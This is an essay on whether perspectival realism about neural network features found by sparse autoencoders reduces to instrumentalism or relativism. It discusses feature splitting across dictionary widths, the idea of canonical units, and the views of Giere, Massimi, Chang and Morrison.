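# Whether perspectival realism about neural network features collapses into instrumentalism or relativism

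## Feature dictionaries and the problem of their size

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are small neural networks that researchers use to break another network's internal activity into parts that people can interpret. These parts form a dictionary, and the researcher chooses its size before training the SAE. Dictionaries of different sizes for the same network contain different parts. In other fields too, successful models of the same thing often disagree, and perspectival realism is one response from philosophers of science. It holds that people always gain knowledge from some perspective, but that this knowledge is of a world that does not depend on the perspective. Critics reply that, when challenged, this position turns into one of two older ones, instrumentalism or relativism.

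### Activations, neurons and superposition

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. For each token, every layer of the network computes a list of numbers, called the layer's activations. A list of n numbers is a vector, an arrow in n-dimensional space. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) studies a layer of 512 neurons in a small language model, so each token yields a vector of 512 numbers. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to explain networks by the workings of their parts, so they have to settle what the parts of such a vector are.

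Single neurons are poor units for interpreting a network because many are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. One neuron in the model Bricken and colleagues studied responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. In Inception v1, an older image-recognition network, one neuron responds to the faces of cats and the fronts of cars. Someone who knows that such a neuron is active therefore knows very little about what the network is responding to. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) reports the same problem with attention heads, the components that carry information from one token to another.

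The usual explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions. A feature is, roughly, a property of the input, such as "is written in French". *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example. Two features are each present (1) or absent (0), and the network stores only their difference, $h = f_1 - f_2$. A value of 1 then means the first feature is present, −1 means the second is, and 0 means neither is. The scheme fails only when both are present and cancel out. If each is present independently with probability $p$, that happens with probability $p^2$, or once in ten thousand inputs when $p$ is one in a hundred. A network can therefore represent many features with few errors, provided that each is rare. The drawback is that feature directions overlap and a typical neuron contributes to many of them.

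Polysemantic neurons do not prove superposition, though. Shi and colleagues point out that if two perpendicular feature directions are rotated 45 degrees from the neuron axes, both neurons respond to both features even though the directions do not overlap. Superposition remains a hypothesis about any given network, and researchers built SAEs on that hypothesis.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

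If features outnumber dimensions, older techniques such as principal component analysis cannot find them all, since they return at most as many directions as there are dimensions. An SAE has no such limit. Let $x$ be an activation vector and let $m$ be the width of the dictionary, the number of its entries. Each entry is a latent. The first half of the SAE, the encoder, computes one number for every latent $i$:

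$$f_i(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(e_i \cdot x + b_i)$$

The product $e_i \cdot x$ measures how strongly $x$ points along the vector $e_i$, the number $b_i$ sets a threshold, and the function ReLU replaces every negative result with zero. The latent is active when $f_i(x)$ is above zero. The second half, the decoder, then tries to rebuild the original vector:

$$\hat{x} = c + \sum_{i=1}^{m} f_i(x)\, d_i$$

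Here $d_i$ is the latent's direction in the activation space and $c$ is a constant offset. The reconstruction $\hat{x}$ is thus a weighted sum of directions, with the activations of the latents as weights. Training adjusts $e_i$, $b_i$, $d_i$ and $c$ to make the following loss as small as possible, on average over a very large number of activation vectors:

$$L = \|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_{i=1}^{m} f_i(x)\,\|d_i\|$$

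The first term, the reconstruction error, is small when the weighted sum is close to the real activation vector, so training on it pushes the dictionary to fit the network's activations. The second term, the sparsity penalty, grows with the total activity of the latents, so training pushes most of them to zero on any one input. Without the factor $\|d_i\|$, the length of the direction, training could lower the penalty by shrinking every activation and lengthening every direction to match, even though the latents were no sparser. The researcher sets $\lambda$, and a higher value gives fewer active latents and a worse reconstruction. This form of the loss comes from *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024), which applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial language model from Anthropic. Its three dictionaries had about 1, 4 and 34 million latents. In each,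 fewer than 300 latents were active on an average token, and the reconstruction accounted for at least 65% of the variance of the activations.

The researcher chooses the width $m$, the number of latents, and training does not adjust it. The number of features in the network, if there is such a number, is unknown. Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 latents on the same 512 neurons. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, trained eight SAEs on one layer of GPT-2 Small, an early language model from OpenAI, doubling the width each time from 768 to 98,304. The mean squared error fell with every doubling, from 2.72 to 1.14, so it did not level off at a width that could be taken as the right one. Always preferring the widest dictionary does not solve the problem either. As Sharkey and colleagues observe,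 the limit of that process is a dictionary with one latent for every data point, which would explain nothing.

For this reason latents and features need separate names, although the early papers use "feature" for both. A latent is an entry in an SAE's dictionary, with its direction and its activation. A feature is a property that the network represents and uses, and that a latent is supposed to pick out. Shi and colleagues keep the word "latent" because the match between latents and features is what researchers hope to establish. "Feature" is the less well-defined term, since Sharkey and colleagues find no satisfactory formal definition of it in the field.

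It is still fairly clear what would count as evidence for a match. Bricken and colleagues found a latent that is active on Arabic script, which makes up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the latent is active, and 98% of those on which it is strongly active. This alone could be a fact about the text and not about the network. So they also removed the latent's contribution from the activations and ran the rest of the network, and its predictions of Arabic tokens got worse. The SAE's training loss contains no information about the network's output, so training cannot have built this effect in. They picked this latent because it was easy to analyse, and few others have been checked as thoroughly.

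### One latent becomes three

Base64 is a way of writing binary data, such as an image in an e-mail, using letters, digits and two other characters. In the dictionary with 512 latents, Bricken and colleagues found one latent for base64, which appears to be active on every token of a base64 string. In the dictionary with 4,096 latents they found three, which together are active on about the same tokens. One is active mainly on letters in base64 strings and another mainly on digits. The third puzzled them until a token that decodes to six spaces in a row helped them see that it responds to base64 strings that encode ASCII, or ordinary readable text. The dictionary with 16,384 latents had many more latents for base64. This pattern, in which several more specific latents in a wider dictionary replace one broad latent in a narrower one, is known as feature splitting, even though the term refers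 to latents.

Splitting also occurs in large models. In Claude 3 Sonnet, Templeton and colleagues found one "San Francisco" latent in the narrowest dictionary, two in the middle one and eleven in the widest. Not every change between widths is a split. Bricken and colleagues saw latents merge as well as split from one width to the next, and Templeton and colleagues found a group of earthquake latents in the two wider dictionaries with no related latent nearby in the narrowest.

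A split may reveal that the network distinguished letters from digits in base64 all along, and that the narrow dictionary was too small to show it. There is some evidence for this. The direction of the digit latent raises the probability of further base64 characters, but raises the probability of digits much less. This makes sense because the tokenizer would have joined two neighbouring digits into a single token, so a lone digit suggests that the next character is not a digit. The network's predictions reflect this regularity, and the wider dictionary revealed it even though nobody was looking for it.

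But the loss alone can also produce a split. Shi and colleagues describe a test by Makelov and colleagues on artificial data with two underlying features, each a cloud of random points in a 100-dimensional space, and no finer structure. Over a wide range of penalty weights, a randomly generated dictionary with 1,000 latents had a lower loss than the best dictionary with two.

Leask and colleagues illustrate a related problem with coloured shapes. Suppose that a network represents three colours and three shapes, each with its own direction. It represents a blue square by adding the directions for "blue" and "square", which have length 1 and are at right angles. A dictionary with six latents, one for each colour and each shape, rebuilds the resulting vector exactly with two active latents, at a sparsity penalty of $2\lambda$. A dictionary with nine latents can have one for each combination.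 Its "blue square" latent alone rebuilds the same vector exactly, and because the vector has length $\sqrt{2}$, the penalty is about $1.41\lambda$. The wider dictionary therefore has the lower loss, although none of its latents is one of the six features that the network uses.

So a wider dictionary may show real distinctions that a narrower one merges, or it may just divide the same material in a way that happens to be efficient. We cannot tell which from the latents alone. In the base64 case, the different effect on digits is evidence for a real distinction, but it does not settle whether the network has three features or one feature with internal variation.

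### The hope for canonical units

Bricken and colleagues explained splitting by conjecturing that there is an "idealized set of features" that the method would return if the dictionary could be arbitrarily large. A narrow dictionary would then summarize that set with less specific entries, and the choice of width would matter less than it seems to.

Leask and colleagues made this hope more precise with the term "canonical units", meaning a set of features that is unique, complete and atomic. The set is unique if no other set has an equal claim, so that two careful researchers would end up with the same one. It is complete if it leaves out nothing the network represents. Templeton and colleagues found that even their widest dictionary was incomplete, because it had latents for only about 60% of London's boroughs, although Claude 3 Sonnet could name all of them. The units are atomic if none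 of them breaks down into others. A "blue square" latent is not atomic if "blue" and "square" are available.

Leask and colleagues concluded from their experiments that no single SAE width yields a list of canonical units, though they left open whether such units exist. If canonical units existed and SAEs found them, the list would be the right description, every other dictionary would be a better or worse approximation to it, and few philosophical problems would remain for plain realism.

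### Realism, instrumentalism and relativism

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Realism* describes realism as a positive attitude toward the content of the best theories, including what they say about unobservable things. Features are unobservable in this sense, because researchers can read every activation in a network exactly but can only infer its features. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Perspectivism in Science* takes from the philosopher Stathis Psillos the three commitments that usually make up realism: a world exists independently of minds and theories, people can have justified true beliefs about it, and scientific terms refer to things in it.

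The first commitment needs care because people built the network. A realist about features has to mean that what the network computes doesn't depend on which dictionary somebody later trains on it, or on whether anybody trains one. Hardly anyone would deny that, but the other two commitments are harder to keep. If "the base64 feature" refers to something in the network, it should be possible to say what, yet the narrow dictionary offers one candidate and the wider one offers three. A realist would say of the latent that the network represents base64 text and that this latent is how we found that out.

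Instrumentalism is the view that we should accept a scientific model as a tool for prediction and control, not as a description of what exists. The classic case, described in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Realism and Antirealism*, is the dispute over Copernicus's sun-centred system. Cardinal Bellarmine accepted the system as a useful instrument that fitted the appearances, whereas Galileo held that the planets really go round the sun. An instrumentalist about features would claim only that a latent helps predict when the network will produce more base64. Bricken and colleagues asked whether features might be "just a convenient post-hoc description". They said they were agnostic, but leaned somewhat towards the view that features are more than that.

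Relativism is the view that the truth of a claim depends on a perspective or framework, so that incompatible claims can each be true relative to their own. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Relativism* separates a strong form from a weak one. In the strong form, the same judgment is true in one framework and false in another. In the weak form, a judgment that is true in one framework may have no expression in the other, just as a dictionary without a latent for base64 digits can't be used to report on them. The strong form is the one that alarms realists. In the base64 example, it implies that "the network has exactly one base64 feature" is true relative to the narrow dictionary and false relative to the wide one, and that there is no further fact about the network.

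Some descriptions depend on a framework without making truth relative. The same temperature is 20 degrees in Celsius and 68 in Fahrenheit. The number of latents can also vary between dictionaries without raising a problem, because it is a fact about the dictionaries. The threat of relativism arises when claims about the network's own features vary with the dictionary.

Realists usually argue that a theory that works very well is probably true. With SAEs, this argument supports several different lists of features at once, because dictionaries of very different widths all work fairly well. A perspectival realist treats each dictionary, together with the choices behind it, as a perspective, and holds that several of these perspectives can give knowledge of something real in the network. The question is whether this position is stable.

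One objection to perspectival realism is that it adds nothing to instrumentalism. Without the parts of each dictionary that depend on the choice of width, the realist may be left claiming only that dictionaries are useful for predicting and steering the network, which the instrumentalist already accepts. Another objection is that it leads to relativism. If a narrow dictionary with one base64 feature and a wide one with three are both right about which features the network has, then the network has exactly one base64 feature and also exactly three. This is a contradiction unless the truth about the network itself changes with the width of the dictionary.

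## What perspectival realism says about a network feature

Whether either objection succeeds depends on which version of perspectival realism it is aimed at. Ronald Giere, whose *Scientific Perspectivism* (2006) brought the view into recent philosophy of science, ties truth to a perspective. Michela Massimi ties only our knowledge to a perspective, while Hasok Chang extends the dependence to what exists. Their examples come from physics, astronomy and brain imaging, and nobody seems to have defended perspectival realism about network features under that name. Philosophers have discussed SAEs in connection with other views. For example, *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models* (2026) discusses what SAE features mean for holism, roughly the view that words get their meaning from their place in a whole language. Giere, Massimi and Chang might not accept every detail of how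 their positions are applied to SAEs here.

### Three readings of one claim

A researcher might claim that a network has feature F, where F is the property of being a digit in a base64 string. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) distinguish two things that researchers often conflate when they use the word "feature". The vehicle is whatever inside the network carries the information, such as a direction in its activation space. The content is what the information is about, here base64 digits. So the claim is that something in the network carries the content F and that the network uses it. A latent is a researcher's candidate for the vehicle, and its label is a guess at the content. Either can be wrong. A plain realist adds that the claim is true or false regardless of which dictionaries anyone trains.

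Giere starts from colour vision. The colour we see depends on the surface, the light and our retinas, and animals with other eyes see the same real surface differently. He extends this account to instruments. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, a CAT scan uses X-rays and shows the brain's structure, while a PET scan uses gamma rays and shows its activity. He also extends the account to theories, which he treats as families of models that each represent some aspects of their target.

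Perspectival realism's account of instruments is the part that best fits SAEs. On Giere's view, as Massimi (2017) describes it in *Perspectivism*, a measurement is the outcome of a relation between a target and an apparatus with its settings. An SAE's width, the number of latents in its dictionary, is one such setting. Massimi quotes Giere's pattern for a scientific claim: according to a reliable instrument, "the world seems to be roughly such and such". For a network, the claim would be "according to the dictionary with 4,096 latents, the network seems to have, roughly, a feature for base64 digits". Giere does not allow us to drop the "according to" clause and declare the picture complete and literally correct.

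He also judges models by similarity more than by truth. A good model resembles its target in the respects and to the degree that a given purpose requires. The narrow dictionary's single base64 latent may be similar enough for filtering encoded text out of a data set, but it isn't similar enough for predicting the character after a base64 digit. The Encyclopedia questions whether this is realism, because if claims are true only within a modelling practice, their truth seems to depend on what scientists do and want.

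Massimi thinks this concedes too much. For her, perspectivism is a view about how we know things, and she keeps all three realist commitments, with truth understood as correspondence to the facts. She writes that perspectives "cannot sanction their own scientific truths". One of her examples is the crystalline spheres that ancient Greek astronomers thought carried the planets. The spheres gave astronomy a first mechanism for planetary motion, but they did not exist.

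On this reading, the network either has F or lacks it, regardless of the dictionary. The dictionary affects how anyone could find out. The digit latent appeared only in the wider dictionary, but if the network has the feature, it had it all along. Massimi also expects people working from other perspectives to be able to assess the claim. Her version is the most demanding of the three for a defender of SAEs. Two dictionaries that imply different totals for the network's features cannot both be right about the total, so a defender who follows Massimi has to say which of a dictionary's implications count as knowledge.

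Chang's chapter in *Understanding Perspectivism* (2020), edited by Massimi and McCoy, distinguishes three depths of perspectivism. At the shallowest, perspectives are different ways to express the same content, like the Newtonian, Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics. Two SAEs can likewise express the same view of a network in different ways. If we double a latent's activation on every input and halve the length of its direction, the reconstruction and the loss stay the same, because both depend only on the product of the activation and the direction.

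At the next depth, perspectives show different aspects of one object, as when blind men feel different parts of an elephant. *Can SAEs capture neural geometry*, from the interpretability company Goodfire, uses the same image. Goodfire's researchers trained an SAE on artificial data containing doughnut shapes, spheres and Möbius strips. No single latent could capture a whole curved surface, but a group of latents could be enough to reconstruct one. Chang considers this depth compatible with ordinary scientific realism, because we might combine enough partial views into one true picture.

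The third depth is Chang's own position. Talk of elephants assumes that a well-formed object is already there for us to view from several sides. Goodfire's experiment had such objects because the researchers put the doughnuts and spheres into the data themselves. Chang argues that science in general has no such object to compare its descriptions with. In his view, we always describe nature in the concepts of some framework, and so "ontology itself is perspectival". For networks, this means there is no fact about which features a network has until somebody adopts a way of dividing its activity into features. One good framework may include a base64-digit feature that another good framework lacks, and neither has to reduce to the other.

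This is less permissive than it sounds. Chang counts a statement as true if a coherent activity needs it, and an activity is coherent if its operations fit together in a way that helps achieve its aim. Suppose researchers suppress an "Arabic" latent, expecting the network to get worse at predicting Arabic, but its predictions stay just as good. Their activity has failed, and redescribing it won't change that.

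A realist about network features has a reply to Chang that a realist about atoms lacks. People can read every weight and activation in a network, so they have a complete description of the object before anyone trains an SAE. Chang could respond that the description is complete only in the vocabulary of weights and activations, which doesn't include features. The realist's reply still shows that all dictionaries for a network can be checked against one object that everybody can inspect, which is more than Chang grants for science in general, but it doesn't show that the object comes already divided into features.

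### One true decomposition, or several useful ones

Many researchers write as if a network divides into features in a single correct way. Williams and colleagues call this assumption the One True Decomposition, and they find it in Sharkey and colleagues' description of the field's aspiration as "carving neural networks at their joints". The field could manage with a weaker belief. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) describes mechanistic interpretability as guided by the belief that networks have a mechanistic description that humans can understand and uncover. Perspectival realists can accept this belief, because it would be true whether there were one such description or several. Massimi's version of perspectival realism could even allow a single set of facts about a network's features, as long as no one dictionary is the privileged way to learn them.

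Williams and colleagues reject the One True Decomposition, the assumption that a network has a unique correct decomposition. They argue that feature splitting looks like a defect only to someone who makes this assumption. Biologists study ecosystems, organisms, organs, cells and molecules, and none of these is the single correct level. A neuron's firing is a simple step in one mechanism, but it also has a mechanism of its own, in which ion channels open and close, and neither mechanism needs to be more real than the other. Williams and colleagues recommend explanatory pluralism, the view that scientific understanding often requires several models that cut across one another and serve different aims. On this view, researchers should judge a decomposition by how well it supports causal understanding, prediction and intervention, rather than by how well it matches one "real" structure of the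 network.

The comparison with biology fits feature splitting only in part. Ion channels are parts of a neuron, and their opening and closing produces its firing. The digit latent is not part of the broad base64 latent and does not produce its activity, since separate SAEs compute the two from the same activation vector. The two latents are related more like "spaniel" and "dog", which can both be true of the same animal without describing different levels of mechanism. Anyone who uses the biological comparison to justify keeping both base64 dictionaries would have to show that the network itself builds the broad feature out of the specific ones. Otherwise, they would need another argument for classifying at two levels of detail.

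Explanatory pluralism is compatible with realism but does not require it. Williams and colleagues do not present it as a form of realism, and two of their three criteria, prediction and intervention, are ones an instrumentalist would choose. The third, causal understanding, seems to require more, because a latent can hardly help us understand what causes the network's output unless something in the network corresponds to the latent and does some of the causing. A pluralist can also deny that there is one uniquely real structure and still hold that good decompositions capture real structure. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) takes a stricter view. It defines the field as the study of explanations that are, among other things, ontic, and notes that people who are not realists may produce only epistemic explanations, because they may not believe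 that the entities in their theories exist. By that definition, a pluralist who takes no view on whether features exist may not be doing mechanistic interpretability.

Perspectivism entails pluralism, as Massimi and McCoy put it in their introduction, but not the reverse. Massimi wants several perspectives because they help us track the truth, not just because they are useful. She contrasts her view with the pragmatic realism of Sandra Mitchell. In Mitchell's example, scientists model protein folding in living cells, in the test tube and on the computer, and choose among the models according to purpose. A perspectival realist of Massimi's kind would keep both base64 dictionaries only if each led to something true about the network that would be hard to learn from the other.

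### Is every width a valid view?

The simplest and most permissive version of perspectival realism about dictionaries is that a dictionary of any width gives a valid view of the network's features. A good test of this permissive version is the dictionary with one latent for every data point, which Sharkey and colleagues mentioned as the limit of ever wider dictionaries.

Such a dictionary is easy to write down. Take $N$ different activation vectors $x_1, \dots, x_N$, all scaled to length 1. The product $x_i \cdot x_j$ of two different vectors is then always below 1, so we can pick a number $t$ below 1 that none of these products exceeds. Give the SAE $N$ latents, set the offset $c$ to zero, and choose

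$$d_i = x_i, \qquad e_i = \frac{x_i}{1-t}, \qquad b_i = -\frac{t}{1-t}$$

Latent $i$ has the activation $(1-t)/(1-t) = 1$ on its own vector. For any other stored vector $x_j$, $x_i \cdot x_j - t$ is zero or negative, so ReLU returns zero. Each stored vector activates exactly one latent, and the reconstruction is perfect.

The memorising dictionary has a sparsity penalty of exactly $\lambda$ per vector. With a zero offset, no dictionary of any width can reconstruct these vectors exactly with a lower penalty, because the weighted directions must add up to a vector of length 1, and a sum of vectors is never longer than the sum of their lengths.

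A dictionary with a separate latent for every token the researcher collected is worthless as a view of the network. One latent stands for the fortieth token of a particular e-mail and another for the forty-first. If she collects different text, every latent changes, although the network has not. The permissive version of perspectival realism would still have us say that the network represents and uses all of these "features". That conflicts with the realist's first commitment, that the network's computation does not depend on anybody's dictionary.

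A defender might try to exclude the memorising dictionary by requiring that a dictionary also work on new text. That dictionary fails because, when a new vector is not close to any stored one, no latent is active and the reconstruction is zero. But *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) describes a related limit that passes. Its SAEs keep only the $k$ most active latents on each input and set the others to zero. With $k = 1$ and infinitely many latents, packed densely enough to point in every direction, some latent always lies along the new vector and can rebuild it perfectly. The paper calls this dictionary "completely structure-less and uninteresting".

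The problem with an infinite dictionary also occurs in milder forms at finite widths. In Makelov and colleagues' test, a random dictionary had a lower loss than the best one of the right size. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025) describes a regime in which SAEs learn far fewer features than they have latents. Gao and colleagues warn that comparing reconstruction errors across widths is unfair, because a low error is easier to achieve with more latents.

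None of the three philosophers holds the permissive version. Giere speaks of *reliable* instruments, Chang speaks of *good* perspectives, and Massimi denies that a perspective can certify its own claims. Their published views therefore include a restriction, but not an account of what that restriction means for an SAE.

### What "valid" has to mean

Gao and colleagues propose four measures of a dictionary's quality besides good reconstruction, which they do not treat as the goal. They did not apply these measures to their infinite dictionary, but we can estimate how it would score.

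One measure is how much worse the network's predictions get when the reconstruction replaces the real activations. With Gao and colleagues' largest dictionary, which has 16 million latents, GPT-4's predictions became about as good as those of a model trained with 10% of its computing power. The infinite dictionary would do no damage, since its reconstructions are perfect. Another measure is how well the best single latent predicts the answer to each of 61 yes-or-no tasks, on matters such as sentiment or the language of a text. The test uses the latents' values before most of them are set to zero, when each value just measures how far the activation vector points along a certain direction. A dictionary with latents in every direction contains the best direction for every task, so it would do very well here too. Gao and colleagues caution that this measure relies on strong assumptions about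 which features are natural.

The infinite dictionary does worse on explanations. Gao and colleagues ask whether a simple explanation is both necessary and sufficient for a latent's activity. One feature, for example, is active at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". The explanation "active on the word *stop*" covers those cases, but also many in which the feature is inactive. In the infinite dictionary, each latent is active on a single activation pattern, so an accurate explanation would in effect have to pick out one text or a few very similar ones, which would keep it from being simple.

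Their remaining measure is whether removing one latent affects only a few of the network's possible outputs. The infinite dictionary fails this test completely because only one latent is active at a time, so removing it removes the entire vector and everything the network had stored in it. The dictionary never divides the activity into parts with their own effects, and finding such parts was the reason for training an SAE.

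This suggests a restricted version of the thesis, on which dictionaries of different widths can each give knowledge of a network's features, but only through latents that meet two conditions. First, the latent must be active on many different inputs that share some property F, including new ones, and mostly inactive on inputs without F. Second, changing that latent alone must change the network's later computation in the way we would expect if the network used F.

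The first condition is not enough without the second. *Are the features learned by the model the same as the features learned by SAEs?* (2024) raises the worry that SAEs find features of the data set rather than the model. The best way to compress activations may not match what the network does with them. The second condition connects the latent to the network. Bricken and colleagues tested the Arabic latent by removing it, and it meets this condition.

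Both conditions apply to individual latents; a whole dictionary is too large to call valid or invalid. By Gao and colleagues' account, only 12 million of the 34 million latents in Templeton and colleagues' widest dictionary were alive, meaning active at least once in 10 million tokens. The other 22 million support no claims about Claude 3 Sonnet, even if other latents in the dictionary do. "Every width is a valid view" should therefore become something like "at several widths, some latents support true claims about the network".

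It is harder to say how strict the conditions should be. If they are too lax, they again allow memorisation. If they are so strict that only one dictionary passes, they bring back the One True Decomposition. Gao and colleagues found that their measures generally improved with width, which a believer in a single correct decomposition could take as a sign that wider dictionaries are closer to it. But they also found a trade-off when they varied the number of latents active at once. More active latents made explanations in terms of token patterns worse but improved the results on the yes-or-no tasks and on the removal of single latents, so no setting was best on every measure. That is some support for keeping several dictionaries, although the trade-off might reflect the measures more than the network.

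A latent that meets both conditions does not establish realism, because an instrumentalist can agree that it predicts the network's behaviour on new inputs and helps us control it. A perspectival realist has to add that the latent works because the network represents and uses F, and that the network would have represented and used F even if nobody had trained the dictionary. Massimi can say this without qualification, Giere can say it only from within a perspective, and for Chang it makes sense only within a framework that already has a place for F.

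## The charge that the view is instrumentalism under another name

In 2011 the philosopher of science Margaret Morrison argued that perspectivism, at least in Giere's version, is instrumentalism under a new label. Her example is the atomic nucleus, which physicists model in more than two dozen ways, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Most of the models are incompatible with one another, although each accounts for some of the evidence.

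### Two models of the nucleus

The liquid drop model treats the nucleus as a drop of incompressible fluid. It gives a simple formula for the binding energy, which is the energy it takes to pull a nucleus apart into separate protons and neutrons. For a nucleus with $A$ particles, of which $Z$ are protons, the formula begins

$$B \approx a_V A - a_S A^{2/3} - a_C \frac{Z^2}{A^{1/3}}$$

Physicists get the constants from measurements. The $a_V A$ term grows with the volume of the drop, because each particle attracts its neighbours. The $a_S$ term corrects for surface particles, which have fewer neighbours, and the $a_C$ term corrects for the electric repulsion between protons. In a large, highly charged nucleus, this repulsion is so strong that two smaller drops would have more binding energy in total than one big drop, which is why fission releases energy.

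The shell model starts from quantum theory. Protons and neutrons fill separate energy levels, called shells, and a nucleus with 2, 8, 20, 28 or 50 protons or neutrons has full shells, which makes it unusually stable. The drop formula changes smoothly with $A$ and $Z$, so it cannot predict these "magic numbers". The models also give conflicting descriptions of the inside of the nucleus. The drop model treats it as a liquid, in which each particle constantly pushes against its neighbours, whereas in the shell model each particle moves almost freely through an average force from all the others.

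Morrison's argument runs roughly as follows:

1. The nucleus has a definite structure, whichever model physicists use.
2. The liquid drop model and the shell model each predict some of the data well and other data badly.
3. Taken literally, the models give the nucleus incompatible properties, since a drop of fluid is a classical object and a set of shells is a quantum one.
4. Nothing has incompatible properties, so at least one of these successful models is false as a description.
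5. Success on part of the data therefore does not show that a model is true.
6. Someone who accepts a model for its success alone, without grounds for calling it true, is an instrumentalist about it.

Giere could reply that the nucleus is a classical object from the perspective of the drop model and a quantum object from the perspective of the shell model. Morrison answers that physicists know the nucleus is a quantum object. Nobody who calculates with the drop model believes the nucleus is a tiny drop of liquid, so "from the perspective of the drop model" can only mean that the model is useful for certain calculations. We can't simply declare the shell model true either. It rightly treats the nucleus as a quantum object, but its predictions sometimes fail, and it is unclear why. Morrison concludes that perspectivism is here "simply a re-branded version of instrumentalism".

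The Encyclopedia objects that Morrison assumes the nucleus has definite properties apart from any model, which Giere would probably not grant. Massimi can't use this defence because she agrees with Morrison that the nucleus has such properties. Massimi (2018) instead argues in *Perspectival modeling* that the contradiction mainly threatens realists who take each model to describe the essential properties that make the nucleus behave as it does. A more modest realist could hold that the drop model is approximately true about how fission releases energy but wrong about what the nucleus consists of, and then the models would no longer conflict. But this realist has to say which part of the drop model is true and give a better reason for believing it than that it produces the right answers.

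### Dictionaries chosen by task

Leask and colleagues' advice to SAE users fits Morrison's diagnosis well. They found no width that yields canonical units, so they call the choice of dictionary size subjective and recommend trying several widths to see which suits the task. Their examples are probing (reading a property off the activations), unlearning (removing something the network has learned) and steering (changing the network's output by changing its activations). They do not claim that the dictionary best suited to a task is also the truest. Their methods also do not predict which width a task will need, so researchers have to find out by trial.

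Suppose a researcher uses the 512-latent dictionary to filter out encoded text and the 4,096-latent one to predict the network's next character, because each works better for that task. The two dictionaries contradict each other about base64 if both are read as lists of the network's features. So doing well at a task does not show that a dictionary lists those features correctly. If the researcher keeps both because each suits a task, she is treating them as tools, even if she calls her view realism.

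The weak step here is reading a dictionary as a list of the network's features. A nucleus cannot be both a classical fluid and a quantum system, but a token can be both part of a base64 string and a base64 digit, and a network could represent both facts. The dictionaries conflict only if we also assume that each list is complete, or that its entries have no parts. Leask and colleagues' experiments count against making either assumption about any of their dictionaries. A perspectival realist can therefore reject this reading of dictionaries and still hold that many latents pick out real features. This removes the contradiction from Morrison's argument, but she could still challenge the realist to say what calling a feature "real" adds to calling it "useful".

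### What could show a dictionary false

Morrison can say that the drop model is false because quantum theory, which many other experiments have confirmed, rules it out. Interpretability researchers have no such theory of features, but they do have complete access to the networks they study, which physicists lack for their own subject. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, by Kola Ayonrinde and Louis Jaburi, compares their position to that of a physicist who could measure and manipulate every atom at will. This access does settle some questions about which dictionaries are false.

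A researcher can find out that a label is wrong. If she labels a latent "base64 digits" and the latent is also active on phone numbers, she can discover this by reading more activations. She may also find, by removing the latent, that the network does not use what the latent picks out.

A check of this kind may have overturned one of the field's best-known examples. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay published by Goodfire, Cammarata re-examines a circuit in Inception v1 that he and Chris Olah found in 2019. A feature for cars appeared to spread into a set of unrelated dog neurons. They thought the network was storing "car" in this combination of neurons so that later neurons could read it out, and the circuit became the original example of superposition. Cammarata now argues that nothing in the network reads that combination.

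He then argues that superposition was the wrong explanation for Inception v1 altogether. He retrained the network with ordinary improvements to its architecture, keeping the same size and training data. In the last layer, where he had once found almost no interpretable neurons, 99–100% were now easy to interpret. In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, a language model, he estimates that roughly 90% of the neuron responses have one main job, though he warns that the figure depends on what counts as one job. He calls all this a working hypothesis. If he is right, researchers built SAEs to separate features that were never in superposition. SAE dictionaries would then be much like the liquid drop model, still useful for some purposes but based on a false picture of how the object works.

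None of this settles whether to count one base64 feature or three. Someone with complete access to the network could refute the claim that it uses the property associated with a particular latent, but could not refute a way of grouping the network's activity into features from that access alone.

Constructive empiricism, the best-known modern alternative to realism, gives little help here either. Bas van Fraassen argued in *The Scientific Image* (1980) that science aims at theories that are right about everything observable. On this view, to accept a theory is to believe that it is right about what is observable and stay neutral about the rest. "Observable" means observable with unaided human senses. The moons of Jupiter count, because an astronaut could go and look at them, but a particle in a cloud chamber does not, because people see only its trail.

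Applied strictly, this rule makes activations unobservable, since nobody can see the numbers in a chip's memory without instruments. A constructive empiricist would then have to stay neutral about activations as well as features, and no one in this debate wants to draw the line there. We could relax the rule and count as observable whatever a researcher can read out exactly. But then a latent's activation would also count, because it is a simple function of the activation vector, and so would the effect of removing the latent. Ayonrinde and Jaburi compare features to subatomic particles because researchers have to posit both without seeing them. The comparison is misleading in one respect. An electron is too small to see, whereas a feature is hard to see more in the way a novel's theme is, even when every word is visible. Instrumentalists about features need instead to distinguish what a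 network does, including when someone intervenes on it, from what it represents.

### What realism adds to usefulness

If a network really has a feature for base64 digits, that should imply something that the usefulness of the digit latent does not. One candidate is correct prediction under intervention, but an instrumentalist can accept this too, because she values models for prediction and control. If the network uses the feature, strengthening the latent should change the output in the way we would expect. Researchers may even be able to tell in advance which interventions will work. A post in the May issue of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) reports that a feature's connections to later parts of the network predict whether it will steer the model. The instrumentalist can record which latents steer the network and which connections go with steering without any view on what the latents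 represent.

A realist also has a reason to expect a latent to work on tasks that nobody had in mind when choosing the dictionary, since a property the network uses should matter wherever the network uses it. An instrumentalist can accept that a tool has many uses, and may well expect a sixth success after five. But if the latent fails on a new task, the instrumentalist just notes a limit of the tool, while the realist has to explain the failure. Realism is therefore the riskier view, and it gains more support if the latent does transfer.

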